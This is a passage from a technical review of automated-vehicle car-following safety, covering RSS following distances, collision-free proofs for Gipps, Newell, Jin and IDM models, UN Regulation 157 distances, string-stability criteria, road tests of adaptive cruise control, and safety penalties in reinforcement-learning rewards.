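Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of rules that define when an automated vehicle is too close to another and what it must then do. Its following distance uses different braking values for the two cars. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes the worst case this distance is based on, in which the rear car accelerates as hard as it can during its reaction time and then brakes only at a guaranteed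 minimum rate, while the front car brakes as hard as it can.

Let B be the braking that the follower is sure to achieve and B_l the hardest braking of the leader. The formula, which *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) writes out in full, is then

s ≥ v·Δt + a·Δt²/2 + (v + a·Δt)²/(2B) − v_l²/(2B_l)

If the right-hand side is negative, the required distance is zero. The formula has no s0, so it allows the cars to stop bumper to bumper.

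*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives example values of 0.3 s for the reaction time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the follower's braking and 8 m/s² for the leader's. For two cars at 30 m/s, these values require a gap of 70 m, of which about 61 m comes from the difference in braking distance. Each further 0.1 s of reaction time adds about 4.6 m, because the follower may be speeding up during that time.

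*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) applies this to cars that send part of their computing to a remote server, which lengthens the response time. When the gap is too short for the slower remote response but still long enough for switching back to the car's own computer, the car prepares to switch. When the gap is too short for switching back as well, the car switches and brakes.

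Braking is also the general response in RSS. A follower whose gap has fallen below the required distance must brake at B or harder until the distance is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule for two cars driving in the same direction. The proof centres on the condition that the cars always keep enough distance to stop before they collide. The guarantee holds only if the leader never brakes harder than B_l and the follower achieves B once the reaction time is over.

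Supporters of RSS value that it does not depend on predictions. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* notes that with a worst-case rule, there is no need to estimate what other road users intend. It also describes the goal as guaranteeing that a vehicle will not cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will never be in one. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that RSS puts reasonable human caution into a form that a car can check without simulating everyone's future actions, and that it guarantees safety if all road users comply.

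The main objection to worst-case rules is that they make cars too cautious. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* explains IDM's overreaction to cut-ins this way. *Vision Zero* warns that overly defensive driving would block traffic, so a good rule must also allow agile driving. Whether RSS does so depends heavily on the values chosen for B and B_l.

### When a comfort limit and a collision guarantee are compatible

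The effect of these values is easiest to see with two cars at 30 m/s and a reaction time of 1 s. With separate braking values, Gipps' inequality becomes

s ≥ s0 + v·Δt + v²/(2B) − v_l²/(2B_l)

Suppose the follower may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² and the leader can brake at 8 m/s². The follower travels 30 m before braking and about 129 m while braking, and the leader travels about 56 m, so the follower needs a gap of about 102 m plus s0. The table compares this with other assumptions. The last column assumes s0 = 2 m and cars 5 m long, all driving at the minimum gap.

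| Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Gap beyond s0 | Time gap | Cars per lane and hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m | 1.0 s | 2,900 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 49 m | 1.6 s | 1,900 |
| 3.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 102 m | 3.4 s | 990 |
| 3.5 m/s², after accelerating at 2 m/s² for 1 s | 8 m/s² | 121 m | 4.0 s | 840 |
| 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 199 m | 6.6 s | 520 |

A policy that never brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² can guarantee that it will not hit the leader only if it stays more than 100 m back, and other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long. At the 60 m gap of the motorway example, with both cars at 30 m/s, the follower would have to brake at about 5.3 m/s² if the leader made an emergency stop. It could probably do that on a dry road, but it would exceed the 3.5 m/s² limit.

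The practical solution is to use two distances. Beyond about 102 m plus s0, the follower can stop safely within the comfort limit. From there down to 30 m plus s0, it can avoid the leader only if the written limit lets it brake harder than is comfortable, up to 8 m/s². Closer than that, it avoids a collision only if the leader does not brake fully. These figures also assume that the brakes and the road can deliver the deceleration used in the calculation. A safety filter can use the same inequality to decide which of the policy's actions to allow.

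### Newell's model with capped braking

Newell's model shows the effect of adding a braking cap without changing the following distance. The follower drives at the speed limit or at the speed that keeps a fixed time gap, whichever is lower. Jin uses a time gap of 1.6 s, so a car approaching a stationary leader at 30 m/s starts slowing only when its clearance, the distance beyond the preferred standstill spacing, falls to 48 m.

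Jin then caps braking at 2 m/s². At that rate, the car needs 225 m to stop from 30 m/s, but it has only 48 m before it reaches the minimum spacing. It is still travelling at about 26 m/s at that point, and it crashes. Stopping within 48 m would take 9.375 m/s², which is close to the limit of a dry road. Jin reports that the simulated manoeuvre ends 214.5 m past the leader, which corresponds to a cap of 1.67 m/s². With the stated 2 m/s² it would end 170 m past the leader, but the car crashes in either case.

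With 9 m/s², the car first stops at the minimum spacing, 2 m closer than it should, and then reverses to the preferred one.

The crash occurs because Newell's clearance grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed. To stop within a clearance of v·T, a car has to brake at v/(2T). With T = 1.6 s, a car whose braking is capped at 2 m/s² can therefore stop in time only from speeds up to 6.4 m/s, or 23 km/h. Any rule with a constant time gap has this weakness when the obstacle is stationary. In ordinary following, the weakness doesn't show because the leader also moves forward while braking.

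### Jin's multi-phase model

In the second part of the study, Jin keeps a comfortable braking limit and makes the car start braking earlier. At every moment, the model calculates where both cars would stop if the leader immediately braked at a constant rate b_l and the follower braked at b after its reaction time. The result determines the follower's phase.

- In normal driving, the final gap would be at least s0, and the car follows Newell's model with limits on acceleration and braking.
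- In comfort braking, the final gap would be smaller than s0, but braking at b would still avoid contact if the reaction time were half as long. The car now follows a separate braking formula.
- In emergency braking, b would not be enough even with half the reaction time. The model has no formula for this phase.

Jin measures spacing between the cars' rear bumpers, with a minimum of about 5 m, roughly one car length. If s is the distance beyond that minimum, the acceleration in the comfort-braking phase is

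dv/dt = −v² / (2D), with D = s − v·Δt/2 + v_l²/(2b_l)

D is the distance within which the follower has to stop. The formula is the standard one for stopping within a known distance, and the car recalculates the result as both vehicles move.

Jin proves that a car which starts in normal driving or comfort braking never enters the emergency phase. Its spacing never falls below the minimum, it never reverses, and its acceleration stays between −b and the maximum acceleration a. The key step concerns a car at the edge of the emergency phase. There, D equals v²/(2b), so the formula makes the car brake at exactly b. The distance to the edge then changes at the rate

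v_l·(1 + a_l/b_l) + b·Δt/2

where a_l is the leader's acceleration. If the leader brakes at b_l or less, neither term can be negative, and the car does not cross the edge.

The proof therefore depends on the leader never braking harder than b_l. Suppose both b and b_l are 1.67 m/s², Jin's value for comfortable braking, and two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with the 50 m gap that Newell's model prescribes. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower must brake at 4.2 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, even if it reacts instantly. This situation leads into the emergency phase, which Jin leaves for later work. The theorem covers everyday braking but not the sudden full stop for which RSS sets its distances. A larger b_l would cover that stop too, but would bring back the long gaps in the table.

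Jin assumes that the follower can brake at least as hard as the leader (b ≥ b_l), but one step of the proof uses the opposite condition, b ≤ b_l. Setting b = b_l satisfies both.

Two cars can touch before they stop, even if their stopping points are far apart. Suppose both are travelling at 30 m/s, the leader brakes at 3.5 m/s², and the follower brakes at 8 m/s² after 1 s. The gap shrinks by about 3 m before the follower becomes the slower car. A comparison of stopping distances misses this and suggests that no gap is needed, because the follower stops after 86 m and the leader after 129 m. Jin identifies this case in a lemma. The separate-braking version of Gipps' inequality has the same weakness, so a designer who assumes that the follower has better brakes must also check the gap during the manoeuvre. The example values for RSS avoid the problem because they give the follower the weaker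 brakes.

Jin's simulation covers only a stationary leader. The car starts to brake about 302 m from the leader, at about 108 km/h, whereas a car using IDM starts more than 1,000 m away. Jin's car brakes at about 1.6 m/s² at first, and by Jin's formula the deceleration falls to 1.4 m/s² at 10 m/s and 0.6 m/s² at 1 m/s. The braking begins abruptly because the model does not limit jerk.

### What the IDM proof covers

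The collision-free proof for IDM covers more starting conditions than Jin's but relies on a much less realistic assumption about the brakes. Albeaik and colleagues prove that the gap stays above zero for as long as the equation has a solution. The follower may start at any positive gap, even if it is faster than the leader. The leader may brake at any finite rate, as long as it does not reverse.

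The proof relies on one part of IDM's gap term, a·(s0/s)². The braking from this part grows without limit as the gap closes, so no finite closing speed can reduce the gap to zero. The proof leaves out the terms that make IDM brake early, so it guarantees only a tiny gap. In the motorway example, with the follower at 30 m/s, the leader at 25 m/s and a 60 m gap, the formula guarantees about 7 mm if the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s². IDM would normally keep a far larger gap.

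A real car cannot always brake as hard as the model requires. Suppose another car moves in 2 m ahead, travelling 30 km/h slower than the follower. Even if that car holds its speed, the follower has to brake at about 17 m/s² to avoid it, roughly twice what tyres can deliver. The theorem still covers this starting condition because the equation can command any deceleration.

The guarantee also applies only while a solution exists. A follower that starts from rest at a gap smaller than s0 can reverse and, with some settings, reach an infinite speed, as described earlier. Until then the guarantee holds, but only because the follower is backing away from the leader.

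For a car with limited brakes, the safe starting states have to come from a stopping-distance calculation.

### How time steps can break a proof

Some of these proofs treat time as continuous, but a computer updates the car in steps. The order of the calculations within a step can determine whether the cars collide. Jin calculates the new speed first and uses it to move the car. The more common explicit method moves the car at its old speed, and Jin cites an earlier proof that this can cause a collision with a stopped leader even if the cars were safe at every previous step.

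Suppose a car using Newell's model, with a time gap of 1.6 s and a step of 1 s, approaches a stationary leader at 30 m/s with 48 m of clearance. After one step, the clearance is 18 m whether the program moves the car at the old speed or the new one. The model then sets the next speed to 18/1.6, or 11.25 m/s. If the program uses this new speed, almost 7 m of clearance remains after the second step, and the clearance never reaches zero. If it uses the old speed, the car moves another 30 m and ends up 12 m past the point where it should have stopped.

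Jin's proof for Newell's model holds for any time step up to the time gap, because the car then never travels farther than its remaining clearance in one step. With the explicit method, a step of 0.1 s would also be safe in this example, but that proof does not cover it.

Approximating a continuous manoeuvre in discrete steps also introduces errors, though smaller ones. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* adds a margin, s0, that was not in Gipps' original safe-speed condition. Without it, these errors could cause collisions in the model.

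A controller in a real car also works in steps. If it updates its command every 0.1 s, the leader may start to brake just after an update, and the controller can't respond until the next one. The designer should therefore add 0.1 s to the reaction time, which adds 3 m to the gap at 30 m/s.

### The distances in UN rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already requires a minimum following distance for cars with automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's input on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. These systems may operate at up to 130 km/h, but the regulation gives numerical distances only up to 60 km/h.

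| Speed | Cars and light vans | Buses and heavier goods vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s, 3.1 m | 1.4 s, 3.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s, 10.8 m | 1.8 s, 15.0 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s, 26.7 m | 2.4 s, 40.0 m |

From 10 km/h upwards, the time gap for cars is 1 s plus 0.1 s for every 10 km/h. The distance therefore has the same form as the safe-distance inequality, with a 1 s reaction time and a term proportional to the square of speed. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², this distance is just enough for a follower that brakes at about 5.1 m/s². A follower limited to 3.5 m/s² would need 39 m at 60 km/h instead of 26.7 m. The regulation allows harder braking in an emergency, which it defines as one where braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision.

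At any permitted speed, the system must also avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance. After such a cut-in, the car must restore the distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly except in an emergency. The regulation thus accepts a period in which the car is not guaranteed to avoid a collision if its leader brakes to a stop.

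A separate rule covers the cut-in itself, provided that the other car is slower, holds its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 s. The system must then avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

Δv / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This is equivalent to a delay of 0.35 s followed by braking at 6 m/s². For a speed difference of 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 s, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 m. The earlier example of a cut-in 10 m ahead, with the follower at 120 km/h and the other car at 90 km/h, therefore falls within the duty.

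Above 60 km/h, the minimum distance comes from national traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records that the group preparing the rules for higher speeds had worked on following distances "in line with traffic rules" and on smooth driving that would not destabilize traffic. National rules can be hard to turn into a formula. According to oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*, drivers in Austria must keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, which is Gipps' condition in words. The page gives numbers only for penalties, such as a recordable offence for a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 s, or 7 to 14 m at 130 km/h. At that speed, with equal brakes and a 1 s reaction time, Gipps' inequality requires 36 m plus s0, so a designer should not treat the penalty threshold as a safe distance.

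In March 2026, GlobalAutoRegs recorded that drafts of two new UN regulations on automated driving would go to a vote in June. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the new framework in June, and *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes it as the first set of global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

One of the two is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave it the provisional number 185 and started a six-month period, after which it counts as adopted unless countries block it. The UN received the draft on 28 July 2026, so that period cannot end before late January 2027. The draft is a separate regulation, not an amendment to Regulation No. 157, so it does not by itself change the distances in the table.

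Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that approval under the new framework centres on a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer must show that its system is acceptably safe. A manufacturer could include a collision-free proof in that argument, but would then have to justify the braking and reaction times the proof assumes.

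## Checking that disturbances die out along a line of vehicles

A safe gap and a limit on acceleration protect a follower from hitting its leader. In dense traffic, each follower also leads the next car, so a car that reacts safely but late can slow down more than its leader did and pass the larger slowdown back. If each car's drop in speed is 10% larger than that of the car ahead, a drop of 5 km/h grows to 13 km/h at the tenth follower and 34 km/h at the twentieth. Further back, cars may have to stop even though nothing blocks the road.

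A test with two cars can easily miss a disturbance that grows along a line of vehicles. Ward and Wilson (2011), in *Criteria for convective versus absolute string instability in car-following models*, describe a long column at steady speed in which one car is briefly disturbed. Each car behind it deviates for a moment and then returns to steady driving, so every follower is stable on its own, which is usually called local stability. If the largest deviation still increases from car to car, the column lacks what is usually called string stability. Ward and Wilson credit the idea to Herman and colleagues, who derived criteria for both kinds of stability in *Traffic Dynamics* (1959).

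### Three ways to measure a disturbance

Definitions of string stability differ mainly in how they measure the size of a disturbance.

| Variant | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-domain | When the leader's speed oscillates, at any frequency, the follower's speed oscillates no more widely | Growth of any regular oscillation, in a linear model |
| Bounded energy (L2) | The squared deviation, added up over time, stays below a fixed multiple of the same sum for the disturbance | Unlimited growth in total size, though a short peak may still get higher |
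| Worst-case amplitude (L∞) | The largest deviation at any moment stays below a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance | Peaks that grow without limit along the line |

The fixed multiple must be the same regardless of the line's length. *Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability* (2018) calls this requirement the main point of string stability. *Stochastic Lp string stability analysis in predecessor-following platoons under packet losses* (2024) notes that cars can therefore join or leave the line without affecting its stability.

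For linear models, the first two variants are closely related. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026) connects them using Parseval's theorem, which makes a signal's energy the sum of the energies at its separate frequencies. If the energy does not grow at any frequency, the total cannot grow either.

The amplitude variant relates most directly to safety, because a collision depends on the smallest gap at a single moment, but it is also harder to prove. *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018) gives a sufficient condition for this variant in lines of different vehicles with nonlinear control. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) extends an older definition of string stability, which covered only vehicles that start out of position, to include ongoing disturbances.

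Definitions also differ in which cars they compare. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) describes a "strong" frequency-domain version that compares each car with the one directly ahead. Comparing only the first and last cars is more lenient, since one car may then amplify a disturbance if the others reduce it enough to compensate.

### Deriving the criterion

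The strong frequency-domain version leads to a short test for any law of the form dv/dt = f(s, v, v_l). Suppose that all cars are identical and drive at the same steady speed, with a gap at which f is zero. Let σ be a small deviation of the gap from this value, and let u and u_l be small deviations of the follower's and leader's speeds. Then

dσ/dt = u_l − u

du/dt = f_s·σ + f_v·u + f_l·u_l

The three coefficients are the partial derivatives of f at the steady state. The follower's acceleration rises by f_s for each extra metre of gap and by f_l for each extra metre per second of leader speed. It changes by f_v for each extra metre per second of the follower's own speed, and f_v is negative because a faster car accelerates less. A single follower behind a steady leader returns to the steady state whenever f_s is positive and f_v is negative, as they are in any sensible law.

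For the line, differentiate the second equation and insert the first:

d²u/dt² = f_s·(u_l − u) + f_v·du/dt + f_l·du_l/dt

Now let the leader's speed oscillate at angular frequency ω. Each time derivative then becomes a multiplication by iω, where i is the imaginary unit, and the ratio of follower to leader is

G(iω) = (f_s + iω·f_l) / (f_s − ω² − iω·f_v)

This is the transfer function from leader speed to follower speed. Its absolute value is the factor by which the oscillation grows or shrinks at each car. It is at most 1 if

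f_s² + ω²·f_l² ≤ (f_s − ω²)² + ω²·f_v²

Cancelling f_s² and dividing by ω² leaves

0 ≤ ω² + f_v² − f_l² − 2·f_s

This has to hold for every frequency, including those so low that ω² contributes almost nothing. The criterion is therefore

f_v² − f_l² ≥ 2·f_s

Slow oscillations are the hardest to damp. Ward and Wilson reach an equivalent condition by calculating how waves grow along a line of vehicles, and they also find that long waves become unstable first. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives the same inequality in different notation.

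The criterion excludes any design in which a car aims for a fixed distance and responds only to the gap and the speed difference. In that case f_v equals −f_l, so the left side is zero and the line is unstable at any setting. To avoid this, the desired gap has to increase with speed.

### IDM at 15 m/s

For IDM, the derivatives at a steady speed are

f_s = 2a·s∗² / s³

f_l = √(a/b)·s∗·v / s²

f_v = −f_l − a·(δ·v^(δ−1)/v0^δ + 2·s∗·T/s²)

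Both columns describe a line of vehicles travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with v0 = 120 km/h, T = 1 s, s0 = 2 m, b = 1.5 m/s² and δ = 4. They differ only in the value of a. The desired gap s∗ is 17 m and the equilibrium gap s is 17.36 m.

| Quantity | a = 1 m/s² | a = 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| f_s (1/s²) | 0.110 | 0.221 |
| f_l (1/s) | 0.691 | 0.977 |
| f_v (1/s) | −0.815 | −1.225 |
| f_v² − f_l² | 0.19 | 0.54 |
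| 2·f_s | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Result | Unstable | Stable |

Doubling a doubles the right side of the criterion but nearly triples the left. A car that accelerates and brakes more readily makes the line calmer because it loses less of its gap while adjusting to its leader's speed. In this example, if the leader slows by 1 m/s and holds its new speed, the equilibrium gap shrinks by about 1.1 m, whatever the value of a. A follower that loses more than this has to drive slower than its leader for a while to recover the distance, so the next car meets a deeper dip in speed.

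The instability at a = 1 m/s² is mild. Only oscillations with periods longer than about 34 s grow, and the fastest-growing one gains 0.8% in amplitude per car, so it takes about 90 cars to double. The criterion shows only whether a setting is unstable, so a designer who wants to know how much the instability matters also has to calculate the size of G.

The time gap matters less here. With a = 1 m/s², it would have to rise to about 2.4 s to make the line stable. Zhou and colleagues write that a larger b improves stability, but in this example the criterion gives the opposite result. Lowering b to 1 m/s² barely stabilises the line, with the left side of the criterion at 0.225 and the right side at 0.221, while raising b to 3 m/s² reduces the left side to 0.14. A lower b helps stabilise the line by making IDM respond more strongly to the approach rate.

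### How the answer changes with speed

The same car can be stable on an open motorway and unstable in slow traffic. The next table gives the smallest value of a that satisfies the criterion at each speed, with the other settings unchanged. It includes the Improved IDM, whose derivatives are calculated in the same way.

| Speed | Smallest a, IDM | Smallest a, Improved IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 2.00 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |
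| 5 m/s | 1.69 m/s² | 1.69 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 1.57 m/s² | 1.62 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 1.37 m/s² | 1.58 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 1.01 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 0.16 m/s² | 1.55 m/s² |

Near standstill, the criterion reduces to a ≥ s0/T², which Zhou and colleagues also give. Their rule of thumb that IDM is stable with nearly all plausible settings once a exceeds 1.5 m/s² therefore sets the threshold a little too low for short time gaps. With T = 1 s, 1.5 m/s² is enough only above about 12 m/s, whereas 2 m/s² is enough at every speed in the table.

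At 30 m/s, the Improved IDM needs almost ten times the original's acceleration parameter, a, to keep the line stable. The original's stability at that speed comes largely from its oversized gap. At the Improved IDM's shorter gap, the line is unstable with the textbook's a of 1 m/s², so a designer who switches to that model should also raise a.

### OVM and Gipps' model

OVM ignores the leader's speed, so f_l is zero. If V(s) = (s − s0)/T, the other derivatives are f_s = 1/(T·τ) and f_v = −1/τ, and the criterion becomes

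τ ≤ T/2

For disturbances to die out, the adjustment time τ can be at most half the time gap. Keeping OVM's acceleration below 3 m/s² would require a τ of 11 s, and therefore a time gap of at least 22 s, or 660 m at 30 m/s.

The frequency-domain and amplitude variants can give different results for OVM. When τ = T/2, no regular oscillation grows, but if the leader suddenly slows by 10 km/h and stays at the new speed, the follower briefly slows by 10.4 km/h. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter property, overdamped string stability, which excludes such overshoots. For OVM it requires τ ≤ T/4. For laws that use the leader's speed, it requires f_v² ≥ 4·f_s and f_s/f_l + f_v + f_l ≤ 0. In the IDM example at 15 m/s, a = 2 m/s² meets both conditions, and a = 1 m/s² fails the second.

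The evidence on Gipps' model looks contradictory. IDM's creators argued that it produces no instabilities unless random fluctuations are added, but *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* simulates the simplified version and shows small disturbances from merging cars growing into stop-and-go waves.

The order of calculation within a time step may explain part of the disagreement. If the gap equals s0 + v_l·Δt, the safe-speed formula returns v_l, so the follower adopts its leader's speed one step later. If the program then moves all cars at their new speeds, the gap again equals s0 + v_l·Δt, now with the leader's new speed. Each car therefore repeats its leader's speed changes, and a disturbance neither grows nor dies out. If the program instead moves the cars at their old speeds, or at the average of old and new, slow oscillations grow for any b and Δt according to the linear calculation.

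### Unstable lines without collisions

IDM's designers wanted it to reproduce traffic waves, and Zhou and colleagues note that researchers often choose its parameters for that purpose, but the resulting waves are not fully realistic. In experiments with lines of 25 and 51 cars, speed fluctuations grew quickly over the first cars and more slowly further back, whereas in IDM simulations they grow faster further back. A simulation with IDM vehicles is therefore weak evidence of how far a disturbance would spread through human traffic.

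The proof that IDM keeps a positive gap does not depend on the stability criterion, so at 15 m/s it applies to both the unstable line with a = 1 m/s² and the stable one with a = 2 m/s². A growing wave can bring cars to a standstill without any of them colliding. Real brakes have limited force, however, and growing disturbances make cars towards the back more likely to need full braking. The criterion covers only small deviations, so meeting it does not guarantee safety in an emergency stop.

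A learned policy can stay well inside the envelope and still amplify every slowdown. The envelope limits the acceleration itself, whereas string stability depends on how steeply the acceleration changes with the gap and the speeds of the two vehicles. Training can address this directly. For example, *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), which predicts the trajectories of vehicles in a line, includes disturbance growth in its learning objective.

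### Road tests of commercial cruise control

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* reports data from more than 1,200 miles of driving and judges all seven car models it tested string-unstable. In the two-car tests, a lead car on ordinary cruise control changed speed according to a script, and the test car followed using adaptive cruise control. One script alternated between 55 and 49 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 s. Another inserted five-second dips of 6 to 20 mph. GPS receivers recorded both cars.

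The manufacturers' formulas are secret, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the data:

dv/dt = k1·(s − s0 − T·v) + k2·(v_l − v)

with an additional sensor delay of up to one second. The fitted law was unstable for every car model, at both the shortest and the longest following setting. The criterion suggests that delay was not the only cause. Without delay, this law is stable if

T·(k1·T + 2·k2) ≥ 2

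The fourteen sets of fitted values give results between 0.30 and 0.89, all less than half of what the inequality requires. These cars respond too weakly for disturbances to die out at their time gaps, and delay makes the disturbances harder to damp.

The same researchers then put seven identical full-size sedans behind a computer-controlled lead car, all at the shortest following setting. The leader braked from 50 to 44 mph (80 to 71 km/h). Each car slowed more than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph (40 km/h), where its ACC switched off and returned control to the driver. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, increasing by an average of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph, so it underestimated the instability.

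A car-following law fails the string-stability criterion if it amplifies disturbances in any range of frequencies, so a string-unstable car can still damp others. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had earlier tested a 2015 luxury electric car in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. They judged it string-unstable at both of its extreme settings, but found that lines of moderate length could still damp some disturbances.

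European tests extended the finding to more makes. *openACC* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020) provides data on 11 cars with ACC from three campaigns, two on Italian motorways and one on the AstaZero test track in Sweden. At AstaZero, the leader of a five-car line also used ACC, and its driver created each disturbance by lowering the set speed and then restoring it. A radio link to the last car let the drivers wait for the line to settle before starting the next disturbance. The line amplified these disturbances, especially at short following settings.

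Makridis and colleagues estimated response times of about 1.6 to 2.7 s in normal driving, while the shortest settings at AstaZero kept time gaps of 1.2 to 1.3 s. Responding later than the time gap would be enough to make disturbances grow along the line. If a leader slows by 1 m/s and the follower responds 2 s later, the gap shrinks by 2 m, but a 1.2 s time gap calls for a reduction of only about 1.2 m, so the follower has to slow below the leader's speed to recover the difference.

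In one run at the shortest setting, the minimum time to collision fell from each car to the next, reaching 4 s at the last car. That is well above the 1.5 s risk threshold the researchers cite, but they expected a longer line to reach dangerous values even if the leader braked very gently.

In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) tested ten cars at 30 to 60 km/h on the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary, varying their order and settings, and again found string instability. AA4CC, a team at the Czech Technical University, observed the same instability in privately owned cars on an airport taxiway in December 2019. Seven cars had similar trouble on public roads during a nearly 500 km trip in the Netherlands, and Korbmacher and colleagues report that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable.

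The test results are less consistent on whether a longer time gap solves the problem. Korbmacher and colleagues take the openACC data as evidence that long time-gap settings promote stability, but Ciuffo and colleagues describe the AstaZero cars as unstable in all conditions. The American cars were also unstable at their longest setting, although the disturbance usually grew more slowly than at shorter settings.

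Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which slows the response. Automation need not cause instability. They also describe an experiment with 21 cars on a circular track, in which one automated car with a long time gap visibly reduced the human drivers' stop-and-go waves. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend formally requiring string stability for ACC and automated vehicles, because regulators had treated ACC as a comfort feature and had not required it.

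Another remedy is to respond to the car two places ahead. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) reports that this is enough for string stability in a wide range of scenarios, and that radar can supply the measurement without communication between cars. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024) examined a commercial car that already does this. The minimum time to collision doubled when the function was active, but string stability improved by only about 10%.

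## Building the limits into training: rewards, learned corrections and certificates

An engineer can impose limits on a learned policy during training or while it drives. The training methods differ greatly in what they guarantee. A penalty in the reward discourages short gaps and hard braking but does not prevent them. A learned correction on top of a car-following law keeps only some of the law's properties. A few recent designs produce a network with a proof about its behaviour, but the proofs rest on assumptions that a real car only partly meets.

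### Penalties for short gaps, hard braking and jerk

An early reward of this kind comes from Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*. The reward has much the same parameters as IDM: a desired speed of 15 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 s, a smallest gap of 2 m and a comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s². While the car follows another, each 0.1 s step earns

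r = r_safe + 0.5·r_gap − 0.004·(jerk / 2 m/s³)²

The gap term r_gap reaches its maximum of 1 when the gap is s0 + v·T and decreases on either side. The safety term r_safe is zero until there is a risk of collision, and then falls towards −1 as the braking needed to avoid it rises above the comfortable level. A second, smaller network sets the acceleration for an empty road, and the car uses the lower of the two networks' accelerations.

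The policy trained behind a leader whose speed varied at random, and reached its best average reward after about 8,900 episodes of 50 s each. In one test, the leader braked to a standstill at 9 m/s², and the follower avoided a collision by braking at about 5 m/s². Behind 15 leaders recorded in Naples, the minimum time to collision was 1.99 s, compared with 2.04 s for IDM. Hart and colleagues call the model unconditionally string stable, but their evidence is a few simulations with five followers that carry out every command instantly.

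The design sets a hard limit on acceleration but not on the gap. The program can only turn the network's output into accelerations between −9 and 2 m/s², so even a badly trained network could not command harder braking or acceleration.

Training balances the penalty for breaking a limit against everything else in the reward. Under this reward, going from no braking to 9 m/s² within one step subtracts 8.1 points for jerk, whereas the safety term can never subtract more than 1 point per step. How hard the car brakes in an emergency therefore depends on the weights, which Hart and colleagues found by experiment. Dangers further in the future also count for little, because each step counts 5% less than the one before it. A penalty 5 s ahead has only about 8% of its full weight.

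Larger penalties would help with both problems, but they would still discourage dangerous driving only on average. The algorithm may also fail to find the best policy. Hart and colleagues describe their training runs as quite unstable.

### A barrier function in the reward

*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) derives the penalty from a formal safety condition. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is non-negative when the state is safe. Here it measures the clearance between two vehicles, or between a vehicle and the edge of the road. It is used to calculate a number for each planned action, which is negative if the action would reduce the clearance too quickly. A safety filter would correct such an action, but Xu and Alrifaee allow it during training and apply a penalty proportional to the violation, up to 1.

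The tests used a simulated four-way intersection and model vehicles with a 16 cm wheelbase and a top speed of 1 m/s, so the results do not transfer directly to following a car on a motorway. Each 60 s run was scored as the number of completed crossings, minus the number of collisions and a small deduction for discomfort.

| Penalty based on | Mean score over all settings | Best score | Filter activation of the best policy |
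|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier-based penalty's main advantage is that it needs less tuning. A well-tuned penalty on time to collision performed almost as well, but most settings of that penalty did much worse. The last column measures how much a safety filter would have had to change each policy's actions, and it isn't zero for any of them. A good score does not rule out collisions, because completed crossings can outweigh them.

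A vehicle can violate the formal condition and still gain more reward than it loses in that step, because the condition is enforced only through a penalty. The penalty for endangering other vehicles is averaged over all of them and makes up a third of the safety reward. With five vehicles at the intersection, even the largest penalty for violating the condition towards one of the other four lowers the reward by only 1/12, or about 0.083, per step, while driving at full speed along the planned path adds as much as 0.1.

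### A string stability term in the training loss

String stability is easier to build into training than a safe gap, because the criterion derived earlier depends only on how strongly the acceleration responds to the gap and the speeds. Because a trained network is a fixed formula, backpropagation, which training already uses, can compute these responses exactly.

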